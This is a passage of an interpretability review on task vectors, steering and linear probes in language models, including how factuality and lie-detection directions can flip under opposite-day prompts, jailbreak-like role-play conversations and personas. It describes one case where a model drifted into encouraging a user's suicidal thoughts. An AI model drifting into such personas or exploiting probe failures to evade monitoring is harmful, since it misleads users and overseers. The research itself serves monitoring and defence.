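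A simpler explanation for most of the table is that a vector may work well for triggering one familiar function but poorly for expressing a choice between two. "Give the opposite" is the same instruction whichever word comes first, and so is "repeat the letter". But to translate both ways between English and French, the model has to identify the language and then choose between two instructions. Case swapping fits this explanation less neatly, because "change the case" is arguably a single instruction.

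The extraction method might also be responsible. In a case-swapping prompt, the dummy query used for extraction is either a lowercase or an uppercase letter. If the model has already computed which case to convert it to, the vector extracted from a lowercase query could encode "write a capital" instead of "change the case". The vector would then produce the right answer for about half of new letters. Scoring lowercase and uppercase letters separately for each kind of dummy query would test this.

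The extraction method does limit how well vectors perform on other tasks. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector by gradient descent and added it at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 83 per cent, compared with 38 for an extracted task vector, 37 for a function vector and just under 80 for prompts with examples. Some of these tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, depend on relations within the input, so a single vector can support more than simple word pairs. None of the seven was a two-way task like case swapping, the kind in dispute. If a trained vector also failed at case swapping, the evidence for a real limit would be much stronger.

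Other evidence favours the linear theory, at least as an account of how task vectors form. Dong and colleagues measured which attention links most affected the prediction in a real language model. Around layer 10, each answer token drew on its own example, and by layer 12 the final arrow drew on all the answers. The best layer for injecting the vector was 13. Later examples also affected the vector more than earlier ones, as a version of their theory predicts. Yang, Cho and colleagues found that later layers mostly rotate and stretch an injected vector, which is close to linear behaviour. But this finding covers only the path from the vector to the output, so the whole mapping from "fast" to "slow" could still be nonlinear.

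### Injecting several vectors

If one vector acts like one example, several vectors should allow more complicated rules. A prompt with four examples has five arrows, counting the one after the query. Dong and colleagues overwrote all five instead of only the last, using vectors from five different ten-example prompts. The next table shows Llama-13B's percentage accuracy on two-way tasks.

| Examples in the test prompt | No vector | One vector | A vector at every arrow |
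|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 50.7 | (same as one vector) |
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

The extra vectors added only 1.3 to 2.1 points. On one-way translation and grammar tasks, they slightly lowered accuracy in six of eight comparisons, so the gains are less consistent than the paper claims.

This is a weak test of the conjecture. The prompts with one to four examples gave the model other pairs to learn from, so the rank-one limit did not strictly apply even with one vector. The method with several vectors also drew on more examples in total, which alone could explain a gain of 2 points.

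The zero-example row provides a more useful comparison. In small linear transformers, a task vector performed about as well as one ordinary example. In Llama-13B, it often did much better. On grammar tasks, accuracy was 85 per cent with a vector and no examples, and 56 per cent with one example and no vector. For translation, the figures were 74 and 58. On factual tasks the two were nearly equal, at 69 and 70. These results don't refute the conjecture, because a blend of ten examples could be a better example than any one of them. But "acts like one example" is only a loose description of what the vector does in a real model.

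### Tasks with several parts

Two-way tasks are an artificial test. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) tested task vectors in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B on a more varied set of 3,096 tasks, based on a public set of instructions. They took each vector from a prompt with six examples and had another language model score the answers from 0 to 10.

The vectors worked well on some single-step tasks, such as classifying a topic or turning "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water". They often failed when an answer had several parts. When the task, shown through examples, was to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with the vector repeated the three words in different orders, while the model with examples labelled each one. Scores for giving the right kind of answer were consistently higher than scores for correctness.

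To find out why, Tikhonov and colleagues had Llama-3-8B convert descriptions of cars into short records with a colour, a city and a model name. They compared using one vector at the arrow before the record with using a series of vectors, each copied from the matching point in a worked example. The table shows the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching point |
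|---|---|---|---|
| The label "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The label "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The label "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The model name | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The rows for labels are weaker evidence than they look, because the labels are the same in every record and a vector copied from just before "color" may only contain the word "color". The colours, cities and model names are better evidence. A vector taken just before "green" in the example helped the model write "gray" for a gray car, so it must have contained something like "now give the colour".

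Xiong and colleagues locate part of the problem in the act of adding a fixed vector. When a prompt contains examples, the output u of any attention head can be written exactly as

u = wu′ + b

where u′ is what the head would have produced without access to the examples, w is the share of its attention that remains on the rest of the prompt, and b is what it collects from the examples. A fixed vector can supply something like b, but it does not scale down u′, which depends on the input. Xiong and colleagues store average values of w and b for every head and apply them throughout the prompt and the answer.

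In Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary task vector gave 88 per cent accuracy on converting text to upper case, but only 6 per cent on reversing a list and 2 per cent on removing duplicates. Their method gave 100 per cent on upper case, 52 on reversal and 28 on removing duplicates, while eight examples in the prompt gave 100, 48 and 38. Much of the improvement on reversal seems to come from acting at many positions. In Qwen3-4B, limiting the method to the fixed words around the query cut accuracy on reversal from 39 to 8 per cent. However, a plain function vector does not always fail on these tasks. In Qwen3-8B, one reached 57 per cent on removing duplicates.

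### Adding simple vectors to make composite ones

A task with two steps doesn't always need two separate injections. Todd and colleagues combined function vectors for tasks on lists of words. To name the capital of the last country in a list, they used

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

The subtraction should cancel "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". In a few cases, the combined vector did better than a prompt with ten examples. Other combinations failed, including some whose component vectors worked well separately. Todd and colleagues suggest that addition works when one part of the task selects a word and the other transforms it, because different mechanisms may handle the two parts.

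Later studies report similar results. *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) adds a trained antonym vector to a trained English-to-French vector, to get from an English word to the French word for its opposite. The sum did not do as well as a vector trained directly on the combined task, but it was competitive. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) found that adding subtask vectors approximates the vector for a composite visual task in models that process both images and text.

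These successes suggest that the number of steps doesn't explain why a single vector fails on other tasks. Naming the last country's capital takes two steps but gives one answer. The car records and the list of items to categorise need a different instruction for each part of the answer, and these are harder to fit into one injection at the start.

Adding vectors also requires a working vector for each part, and some parts may not have one. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) divided understanding negation into finding the negative word, such as "not", and finding its scope, the words it applies to. They tested vectors for the two parts separately and did not add them. Vectors for finding the negative word recovered up to about 90 per cent of GPT-J's performance with ten examples and 80 per cent of Qwen3-4B's. Vectors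 for finding scope recovered between 0 and 50 per cent.

The length of the answers can't fully explain this difference. In GPT-J, the vectors had little effect even when the model had to give only the last word of the scope. But the two models scored only 25 and 33 per cent on that version when given ten examples, while a simple baseline scored 57 per cent. The models may therefore have had little ability for a vector to trigger.

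### When task vectors form in small models

Researchers can study when a usable task vector forms by training small models from scratch. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained three-layer transformers to infer a function from up to 63 examples. For linear functions of six numbers, injecting a task vector into a prompt with no examples gave an average squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. Having the examples in the prompt gave a lower error still. Each of these linear functions outputs a single number and so has rank at most one, which means the result doesn't test the limit that Dong and colleagues propose.

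One finding raises a problem for Dong and colleagues' account of where the vectors come from. Yang, Lin and colleagues found vectors only when the prompt began with a special placeholder token and had nothing between each input and its answer. When they put an arrow-like token between the two, they found no evidence that the model encoded the task there, which is exactly where the vectors form in the linear theory. Dong and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their model, the blends at the arrows improve predictions only if training randomly deletes tokens, in which case the blends serve as backups. Whether a model forms such vectors may therefore depend on details of training.

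Yang, Lin and colleagues found that task information tended to spread over several layers in deeper models, which made the vectors less distinct. They strengthened the vectors by adding a training objective that penalised errors the model made when it had only the vector. The vector then worked about as well as a prompt with many examples, and performance with examples stayed about the same. A task vector may therefore be weak because training never pushed the model to put all the information in one place, rather than because the task is too complicated for one vector.

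Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, identify a limit that comes from the training tasks. In one experiment, a small transformer predicted rolls of biased dice. For dice from the training set, the residual stream was approximately

h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + … + βₖθₖ + ν

where μ is an average, θ₁ to θₖ are the task vectors for k dice, and ν represents the latest roll. The weights β were close to the probability of each die given the rolls so far. If the model had trained on enough different dice, it could also predict a new one, but it represented the new die mainly in directions nearly perpendicular to all the task vectors. They prove that a model can't always avoid leaving the space of known task vectors. If the correct predictions vary in far more independent ways than those vectors do, an accurate model has to use other directions.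 Combining vectors for familiar tasks might then miss the information that the model uses for an unfamiliar one.

In another of their experiments, no stable task vector formed. The model had to follow a string of balanced brackets scattered among random tokens, where the next bracket can depend on earlier brackets arbitrarily far back. Even after a long context, the task and the latest token together did not determine the model's internal state.

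## Measurements of when a task direction is present within a prompt

Most of the experiments so far took the task direction only from the last token before the answer, so they don't show whether it was already present a line earlier or whether it lasts once the answer has begun. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined this by repeating the extraction at other tokens. They could tell which task was under way at almost every token they checked. But the extracted vectors made the model do the task in another prompt almost only when they came from the colon just before the answer.

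### Two measurements at each token

The lines in their prompts begin alternately with "Q:" and "A:". Each pair of lines contains the same five format tokens in every task: "Q", the colon after it, the line break, "A" and the colon after that. Any difference between tasks at a "Q" must therefore come from earlier text.

The team used the base versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion. They started with 14 simple tasks. Some were familiar, such as antonyms, capitals and English to French. Others used short lists, such as picking the last of five words or counting the colours in a list of three.

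They measured transfer by copying the residual stream at a format token in a few-shot prompt over the stream at the same token in a zero-shot prompt, as Hendel and colleagues had done at the final token. They chose the best layer for each task and token using 50 queries, then tested it on the remaining queries. Answers had to match the expected text exactly, which underestimates success on antonyms and translation.

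To measure whether the task was readable, the team trained a separate linear decoder for each combination of layer and token. Each decoder gives every task a score, a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, and picks the task with the highest score. The team tested each decoder on vectors that were not used to train it. With 14 tasks, random guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time.

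### Readable at every token, usable at one

Once the prompt contained at least one complete example, the decoders identified the task almost perfectly at all five format tokens. But when vectors were transferred, those from the colon after "A" restored most tasks, while those from the other four tokens had almost no effect on most of them. A few tasks were partial exceptions, including picking the first of five words and naming the company that makes a product. Li and colleagues attribute these exceptions mainly to answers that begin with the same token as the input, which a model can get right by copying.

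The decoders might have been recognising vocabulary instead of the task, since a prompt about capitals contains many country names. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, and accuracy remained high. These tasks still differ in the number of words in their inputs and outputs. A decoder that used only those lengths could reach 56 per cent accuracy, so only accuracy above that level is evidence that the stream encodes the operation.

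Li and colleagues trained decoders to identify the task, while Nadaf used the logit lens to look for the answer, such as "Paris". So this result does not necessarily contradict Nadaf's finding that steering can work where decoding fails, though the two may look like opposites.

A trained decoder can pick up any consistent difference between tasks, whether or not the model uses it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert in a given context if it can be read but has no causal effect on the model's response there.

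Their own experiment shows how such a gap can arise within a few tokens. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and gave models a long sequence of these words, produced by a random walk between neighbouring squares. The models' vectors for the words gradually came to reflect the layout of the grid. The models could reliably continue the walk with a valid neighbour when it was part of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, even though their vectors reflected the grid about equally well in both cases. The experiment concerns relations between words, not tasks like antonyms, but its results make it more plausible that a model could represent a task without being ready to perform it.

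### Whether the test exaggerates the contrast

An injection at "Q" has more difficulty affecting the answer than one at the final colon, because attention heads first have to move its information to later positions. A vector from "Q" could therefore contain usable task information and still fail because the heads don't retrieve it from that position.

Li and colleagues checked this by moving vectors between tokens. When they put vectors from other tokens at the final colon, those from the colon after "Q" partly restored some tasks, but the effect varied widely between tasks and models. They also put good vectors from the final colon at earlier tokens, and several of those locations worked in Qwen3. They acknowledge that the contrast between the final colon and other tokens is therefore a matter of degree.

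Trained vectors provide further evidence that early tokens can influence the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yang, Cho and colleagues added vectors at the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last. Extracted vectors gave only 2 to 3 per cent accuracy there, but a vector trained for that position gave 78 per cent. At least in that model, a vector can work at an early token, but few-shot prompts don't seem to produce a good one there.

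The final colon carries much the same readable task signal as the earlier format tokens, plus whatever makes its vector usable. In the largest Gemma model, Li and colleagues trained decoders on the other format tokens and tested them on the final colon. The decoders identified all the single-answer tasks correctly. On list operations such as reversing three words, they were right 75 to 81 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 3 per cent.

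The two kinds of information also partly overlap. For the simpler tasks, 40 to 60 per cent of the direction the decoders relied on lay within the 20 main directions in which the task vectors vary, compared with only 10 to 25 per cent for most of the list operations.

A model may detect the task at each example's output, then assemble a usable vector when it has to answer. Kharlapenko and colleagues found results consistent with this when they used sparse autoencoders to study an older model, Gemma 1 2B. They found "task-detection" features that respond when the text completes an instance of a task, and "task-execution" features that respond just before the model has to do the task. In prompts with arrows, 97 per cent of the detection features' activity was on the examples' outputs, and 90 per cent of the execution features' activity was on the arrows. Removing the detection features substantially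 weakened the matching execution features on most tasks.

However, the detection features were almost completely inactive on line breaks and arrows, the kind of format tokens on which Li and colleagues' decoders worked. The persistent task signal that the decoders picked up must therefore come from some other activity.

### More examples usually produce a better vector

The usable vector may be present only briefly, but it depends on the whole prompt. Li and colleagues extracted vectors from the final colon of prompts with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples. On 12 of the 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples restored the task better, and this improvement roughly tracked the model's own improvement with those examples in the prompt.

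Part of this improvement may come from function-vector heads attending more to examples that fit only one rule. "Buy → bought" fits only the past-tense rule, while "put → put" also fits copying. Wang and colleagues used ten examples, most of them ambiguous. The heads gave the clear examples 32 per cent of their attention when the examples could not influence one another's representations, and 61 per cent when they could. Adding examples can therefore improve a vector by helping the model identify which of the others are informative.

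In Gemma 3, the vectors also varied less from prompt to prompt as the number of examples grew, and they usually became shorter, which suggests that they were converging on a stable representation. In some Qwen3 models, though, the vectors tended to vary more and become longer, so vectors can improve without becoming more consistent.

The two exceptions among the 14 tasks were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. With 32 examples, the vectors recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy in all three Gemma models, although the models had become much better at counting. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, and that a single vector may not capture or restart that process.

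The Qwen3 results make this explanation less convincing. Counting was hard to transfer there too, but so were translating English to French and picking the first of five words, neither of which seems to need much tracking. Overwriting could also be part of the problem, because it deletes any information about the list already stored at the final token. However, Li and colleagues report that these tasks were also hard to restore with function vectors, which don't overwrite the stream.

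### Longer answers

To find out how long the effect of one injection lasts, the researchers tested tasks with several outputs. Ten tasks applied one rule throughout, such as giving the antonyms of three words or reversing a list, and six mixed two or three different tasks in a fixed order. The researchers injected a vector at the final colon and scored each output separately. They measured the decline only on queries where the model had got every output right when given eight examples, so a failure on a later output did not simply mean that the model couldn't produce that output.

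Accuracy often fell from one output to the next. A single injection was enough for the whole answer on some tasks that repeated one rule or rearranged a list, but on others it worked only for the first output. Accuracy fell most sharply on the mixed tasks, where the vector seemed to cover only the first subtask.

Repeated tasks may also have done better because the model could use its first answer as an example. Once it has answered "rise" to the first word of "fall, everybody, intact", the prompt contains a worked example of an antonym. The model could continue from that example even if the injected vector no longer had any effect. In a mixed task, the same example would mislead the model by suggesting that another antonym should follow. Replacing the first output with an unrelated word would help separate the vector's lasting influence from the model's use of its own answer.

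The decline also reflects how long an injection lasts, which may differ from how long the model's own task state lasts. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the model can attend to the examples before every output, but in these tests it had only the overwritten colon and the text it had generated since.

### One mixed prompt, token by token

In one of the mixed tasks, the model has to give an antonym, then a capital city, then a French translation. After eight examples, the query might be "upper, Greece, artists", and the right answer would be "lower, Athens, artistes". The results suggest the following sequence, although the percentages are averages over all six mixed tasks.

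1. At "Q" and the colon after it, the model has not yet reached the new words. A decoder can already identify the three-part task from the examples, but copying the stream from these tokens to the same places in a bare prompt would usually do little.
2. After "upper, Greece, artists" come the line break and "A". The task is still readable, and there is still no vector that works well in another prompt.
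3. At the colon after "A", a usable vector appears. In a bare prompt, it can make the model give an antonym for the first word, but it usually doesn't lead to a capital for the second.
4. The model writes "lower" and a comma. The stream at this comma now contains information about the capital task. When Li and colleagues copied vectors from such commas to the matching commas in bare prompts, the next output was right 30 to 46 per cent of the time in the Gemma models and 20 to 29 per cent in Qwen3.
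5. The model writes "Athens" and a second comma, where a vector for translation forms. The vector from the first comma is of almost no use by this point. In the tests, outputs beyond the next one were right less than 2 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues also inserted the vector from the colon at the commas. The next output was correct less than 0.5 per cent of the time in every model. This is expected if the colon vector represents only the first subtask, since it would make the model give an antonym for "Greece".

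The comma vectors still did worse than vectors for the same tasks presented alone. The researchers suggest that a later subtask depends on information at both the colon and the comma. That seems plausible, because the model has to select the right word from the list as well as perform the task on it. Li and colleagues did not report a test that restored both tokens together. Tikhonov and colleagues' car records, described earlier, also required a new vector at each point in the answer.

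The surrounding task also affects the vector for the first subtask. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, vectors for the antonym task formed a separate cluster for each of three settings: the task alone, the task three times in a row, and the task as the first part of a mixed task. The clusters were close together, and vectors from all three can make the model produce the same first answer, so this is another small case of a vector that transfers between contexts without being identical in them. The differences might reflect preparation for the later subtasks, or just the country names and other vocabulary in the longer prompts. The clusters come from a two-dimensional projection, which is a poor guide to how far apart the vectors are.

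### Injecting again at each boundary

Li and colleagues conclude that people who steer a model should not assume a continuous task state. They suggest that control may require injecting the task again at the boundaries between subtasks. The comma experiment gives this some support, but its boundaries were known in advance and always had the same punctuation. None of these experiments tested the method in natural dialogue, where the task might change mid-sentence and the researcher would first have to detect the change.

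The results are somewhat more encouraging for monitoring. A decoder might recognise a task long before a usable vector forms, whereas a monitor that looked only for the usable vector would have to check the right token. But these decoders had labelled examples of every task they were tested on, all in one format, so their accuracy is little evidence of how well they would work on unfamiliar tasks or differently worded prompts.

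The evidence for brief, local vectors also depends on a method that copies the activation of one token at one layer. This method could miss a task that the model represents across several tokens, or across several layers as in the deeper transformers of Yang, Lin and colleagues. Injecting vectors in more places may not solve this. When Yang, Cho and colleagues put extracted task vectors at the last five tokens rather than only the last, average accuracy fell from 38 to 18 per cent. Vectors trained for those five positions reached 86 per cent, so the drop came from the extracted vectors, not from using several positions.

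Function vectors provide only a partial check. In Qwen3, they showed the same pattern as task vectors, in that they worked mainly when taken from the final colon and often covered only the first subtask. In Gemma 3, Li and colleagues could not restore tasks in zero-shot prompts with them. They suspect that the vectors need stronger steering because the residual stream grows large in these models' later layers, but they had not confirmed this. The main Gemma results therefore depend on overwriting alone.

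All the prompts were short and regular, with at most 32 question-and-answer pairs about a single task or a fixed series of tasks. The decoders succeeded throughout such prompts, which shows that the task stays readable while the model keeps seeing examples of it, but leaves open whether it would stay readable through several pages of unrelated text.

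## Replayed conversations and directions that change their meaning

The prompts in the previous section stayed on their task, but a conversation can move far from where it began. Lampinen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured what happens to directions for factuality and ethics over whole conversations. They found that a direction can keep its meaning for most inputs but reverse for the ones the conversation is about, a failure that tests on short prompts would miss. Their results bear on task directions only by analogy, but the same method would work for task vectors. An antonym vector, for example, might still work on ordinary words late in a conversation but fail on words that the speakers had redefined.

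### Measuring the same direction twice

The team had a language model write yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. "Yes" was right half the time, so a direction that only distinguished "Yes" from "No" could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

They gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream while the model processed the answer. They trained a linear classifier on the recordings from 90 per cent of the general questions to tell right answers from wrong ones, and its weights are the factuality direction. They then put a scripted conversation in front of the questions, formatted as if Gemma had written the replies, and again scored the answers along this direction. They also wrote a separate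 set of questions about each conversation's topic.

They summarised the scores as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

Here φ(q, a) is the classifier's score for answer a to question q, and the sum runs over all the questions. An answer with a positive score is on the factual side. The next table shows the calculation for two invented questions.

| Question | Right answer before | Wrong answer before | Right answer after | Wrong answer after |
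|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do chakras show up on an X-ray? (No) | 2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Are chakras a religious idea? (Yes) | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Before the conversation, the margin is 3.5 + 1.5 = 5. Afterwards it is −3 + 0.5 = −2.5, although the second question's scores are still in the right order, so a negative margin doesn't mean that every question has flipped. The margin also doesn't change when the scores of both answers shift by the same amount. If the conversation had only lowered all four scores by 3, the margin would still be 5, but a monitor that flagged scores below zero would flag every answer. In one of the real conversations, a milder shift of this kind occurred along with the reversal.

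### Opposite day

The first test used a three-turn prompt. The user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of each real answer, and two examples follow, one placing the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The instruction alone greatly weakened the separation between right and wrong answers to other questions. After the examples, the wrong answers scored as more factual than the right ones. An ethics direction also flipped, and both results appeared in Qwen3 14B as well.

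This direction may have represented whichever answer the model predicted would be correct behaviour, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that it never represented factuality. The opposite-day prompt is a small task prompt, with an instruction and two examples, so a direction that seems to represent a fact about the world may partly depend on the current task.

For the remaining experiments, they trained the classifier on general questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the true answer as factual. A direction that only followed the expected answer would fail on half of this training set.

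### Two conversations that reversed the answers

After each of two replayed conversations, the improved direction still flipped for questions on the conversation's topic. The margin for those questions was negative, while the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. One conversation was part of a published exchange in which Shanahan and Singler talked with a language model about its consciousness. In the other, written by Gemini, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

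Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so a score of 0 means that the model was reliably wrong rather than guessing. The consciousness result is harder to interpret because the scoring treats the model's denial of subjective experience as factual, which is open to dispute. The chakras questions have less ambiguous answers. The identity questions, such as "Are you a large language model?", are supposed to be general, but accuracy on them fell by 27 points after the chakras conversation, so what counts as a general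 question evidently depends on the conversation.

The flip does not depend on one choice of layer. Factuality became readable at around layers 24 to 26, and the topic questions were still the most affected in later layers. This check matters because the team chose their main layer partly by how well factuality could still be read on general questions after the conversations, which could have exaggerated the contrast with the topic questions.

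They also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that scores yes/no answers consistently and needs no labels. It was less robust, and after a long conversation it often misclassified even the general questions.

The main weakness is the small number of conversations. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few because each needs its own questions, and both of the main ones involve role-play or jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards). Their results show that a direction can flip in a conversation, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

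### Arguments, corrections and stories

The flip might have happened because the replayed replies were someone else's words, which Gemma might never have written. To check, the researchers repeated the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies, changing the user's messages slightly where those replies required it. The topic questions flipped in much the same way.

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The scores swung depending on which side the model was speaking for. Scores could also move back after a long run in one direction. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user reveals that the model is being evaluated and asks it to review its answers, and the scripted reply criticises them. This moved the topic margin substantially back towards the correct answers, but not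 above zero. Unexpectedly, it also reduced the margin for general questions, although accuracy on them stayed at 94.8 per cent.

Prompts in which the user asks for a story and the model supplies one had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the scores for questions on that subject. A story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious had a somewhat larger effect, but still far less than the conversations did. Mentioning a false claim at length is evidently not enough to cause a flip. It is less clear which difference matters, because the stories are openly fictional but also differ from the conversations in content and number of turns. A stricter test would present the same text once as fiction and once as the model's own view.

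The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Larger models may adapt more to a conversation, or the smallest one may make less use of long contexts. Results from Qwen3 14B could not show which explanation is right, because it scored only 52.2 per cent on the consciousness questions before any conversation.

### One injection with opposite effects

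The directions so far came from the answer token, which is too late to influence that answer. For steering, the team trained a new classifier on the token just before the answer, where function vectors also come from. The classifier's direction predicts whether the answer will be "Yes" or "No", and the training questions again included opposite-day versions.

On an empty prompt, injecting the direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras or consciousness. After the chakras conversation, the same injection made "No" more likely on the chakras questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still pushed the model towards "Yes". So a direction that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

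This result is the most relevant to task directions because it uses the same kind of injection at the same position. However, it is only one reversal, and the direction promotes one answer rather than specifying a task.

The vector's effect can reverse even if the vector stays the same, because the effect also depends on how the later layers respond (the J introduced earlier), and a conversation can change that response. One possible explanation is that the vector represents something like "this claim is true". After the chakras conversation, Gemma denies true claims about the topic and affirms false ones, so making a claim seem truer would lead it to answer "No". Lampinen and colleagues did not establish the mechanism, and they note that the steering experiment does not test the directions behind the margin scores.

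### A role, a change of mind or a mislabelled direction

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-playing explanation, in which the conversation gives Gemma a character and its representations adjust to what that character would assert. The best evidence is the two-sided argument, where the scores swung back as soon as the other speaker took over. That should not have happened if Gemma had revised its knowledge of the topic. The partial recovery after the correction and the weak effect of stories also fit this explanation. It would explain why replayed conversations work, too, because a script can assign a role as well as the model's own replies can.

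But role-play doesn't always flip a truth direction. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a truth direction to score false claims the figure would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. With a detailed system prompt, the model fully adopted the identity, but the believed claims gained only a small advantage over the rejected ones and stayed on the false side. Using up to 32 questions and answers about the figure's life instead of a description also produced only a small shift.

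These results don't directly contradict the Gemma ones, because the models, personas and questions were all different. Sturgeon and colleagues put each claim in the user's message, not the model's reply. They got similar results when they moved it, so its position is unlikely to explain the difference. The conversations may have had a stronger effect because the model's earlier replies had already asserted the claims in question.

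The direction may instead have represented something besides factuality from the start. This is a common problem with lie-detection probes, which are classifiers that use a model's activity to predict whether its output is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, but the right answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Probes are scored on a scale where 1 is perfect separation of true answers from false ones, 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal. All but one of the existing probes scored below 0.4 on this test in Llama 3.3 70B, so they were responding largely to whether the answer followed the instruction.

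To fix this, they trained a new probe on simple true and false statements, plus questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer. When they placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt, such as one for a flat-earther, the probe scored 0.976 in Llama. It scored at least 0.900 in every persona test they ran on three models, including Gemma 3 27B.

Similar training in the same model therefore produced a direction that held up under personas, whereas the direction found by Lampinen and colleagues flipped. This might be because the persona tests lasted a single turn, used full sentences instead of bare yes/no answers, and measured the model's activity at the end of its reply. Running the newer probe on the replayed conversations would show whether a better direction holds up there too or whether long conversations cause a change that persona prompts don't.

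Work on follow-up questions also suggests that truth directions can pick up other properties. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to recognise correct first answers to trivia questions, then applied it unchanged as the user replied. If the probe measured truth, its score should rise only when the answer became correct. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score also rose on 79 of 80 questions when the model kept a wrong answer after the user asked again. Tran concludes that the score tracks whether an answer persists, although this pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) had already found that even irrelevant context noticeably shifts a sentence's position along truth directions.

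The role-play and mislabelled-direction explanations could both be true. A direction might combine truth with something like "what the current speaker would say", and these would match until the conversation gave the speaker an unusual view. Training on opposite day removes the version of this problem in which the model follows an explicit instruction to answer wrongly, but it doesn't rule out other versions.

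### Drift along the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) directly measured the role a model is playing, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged its residual stream over the responses for each one. The Assistant Axis is the average for the model's normal behaviour minus the average over the characters. A high score along it means the model is close to its usual assistant persona.

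They then had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. Scores stayed in the assistant's usual range during help with coding and writing, but dropped much lower in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The consciousness conversation replayed on Gemma 3 would belong to the philosophical group.

The most recent user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variance in how far that reply moved from the previous one. The position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before, which resembles the rapid swings in the two-sided argument. The rest of the conversation still matters indirectly, because it shapes what the user says next.

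Lu and colleagues interpret a falling score as the model moving away from its assistant persona, which assumes that the axis keeps its meaning. The factuality results are a reason to test that assumption, since a score can also change because the direction has come to mean something else. Their best evidence for it comes from an intervention called activation capping:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

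Here v is the axis and τ is a minimum score. The formula sets the steering strength separately at each token. For example, if v has length 1 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3v when the score h · v is 2, which raises the score to 5, and adds nothing when the score is 6.

Capping several layers at once cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, without reducing scores on tests of ability. It also reduced harmful behaviour in case studies of longer conversations, including one in which Llama had drifted into encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. The axis therefore seems to have kept its effect in those conversations. But this is weak evidence that a factuality direction would be as stable, because a persona can affect every reply in much the same way, whereas a factuality direction has to separate right answers from wrong ones on each topic.

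### Methods that assume a constant meaning

Researchers also usually interpret each feature of a sparse autoencoder as meaning the same thing throughout a text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that the standard training objective treats the features at each token as independent of those at other tokens and assumes that the number of features needed to describe a token stays about the same.

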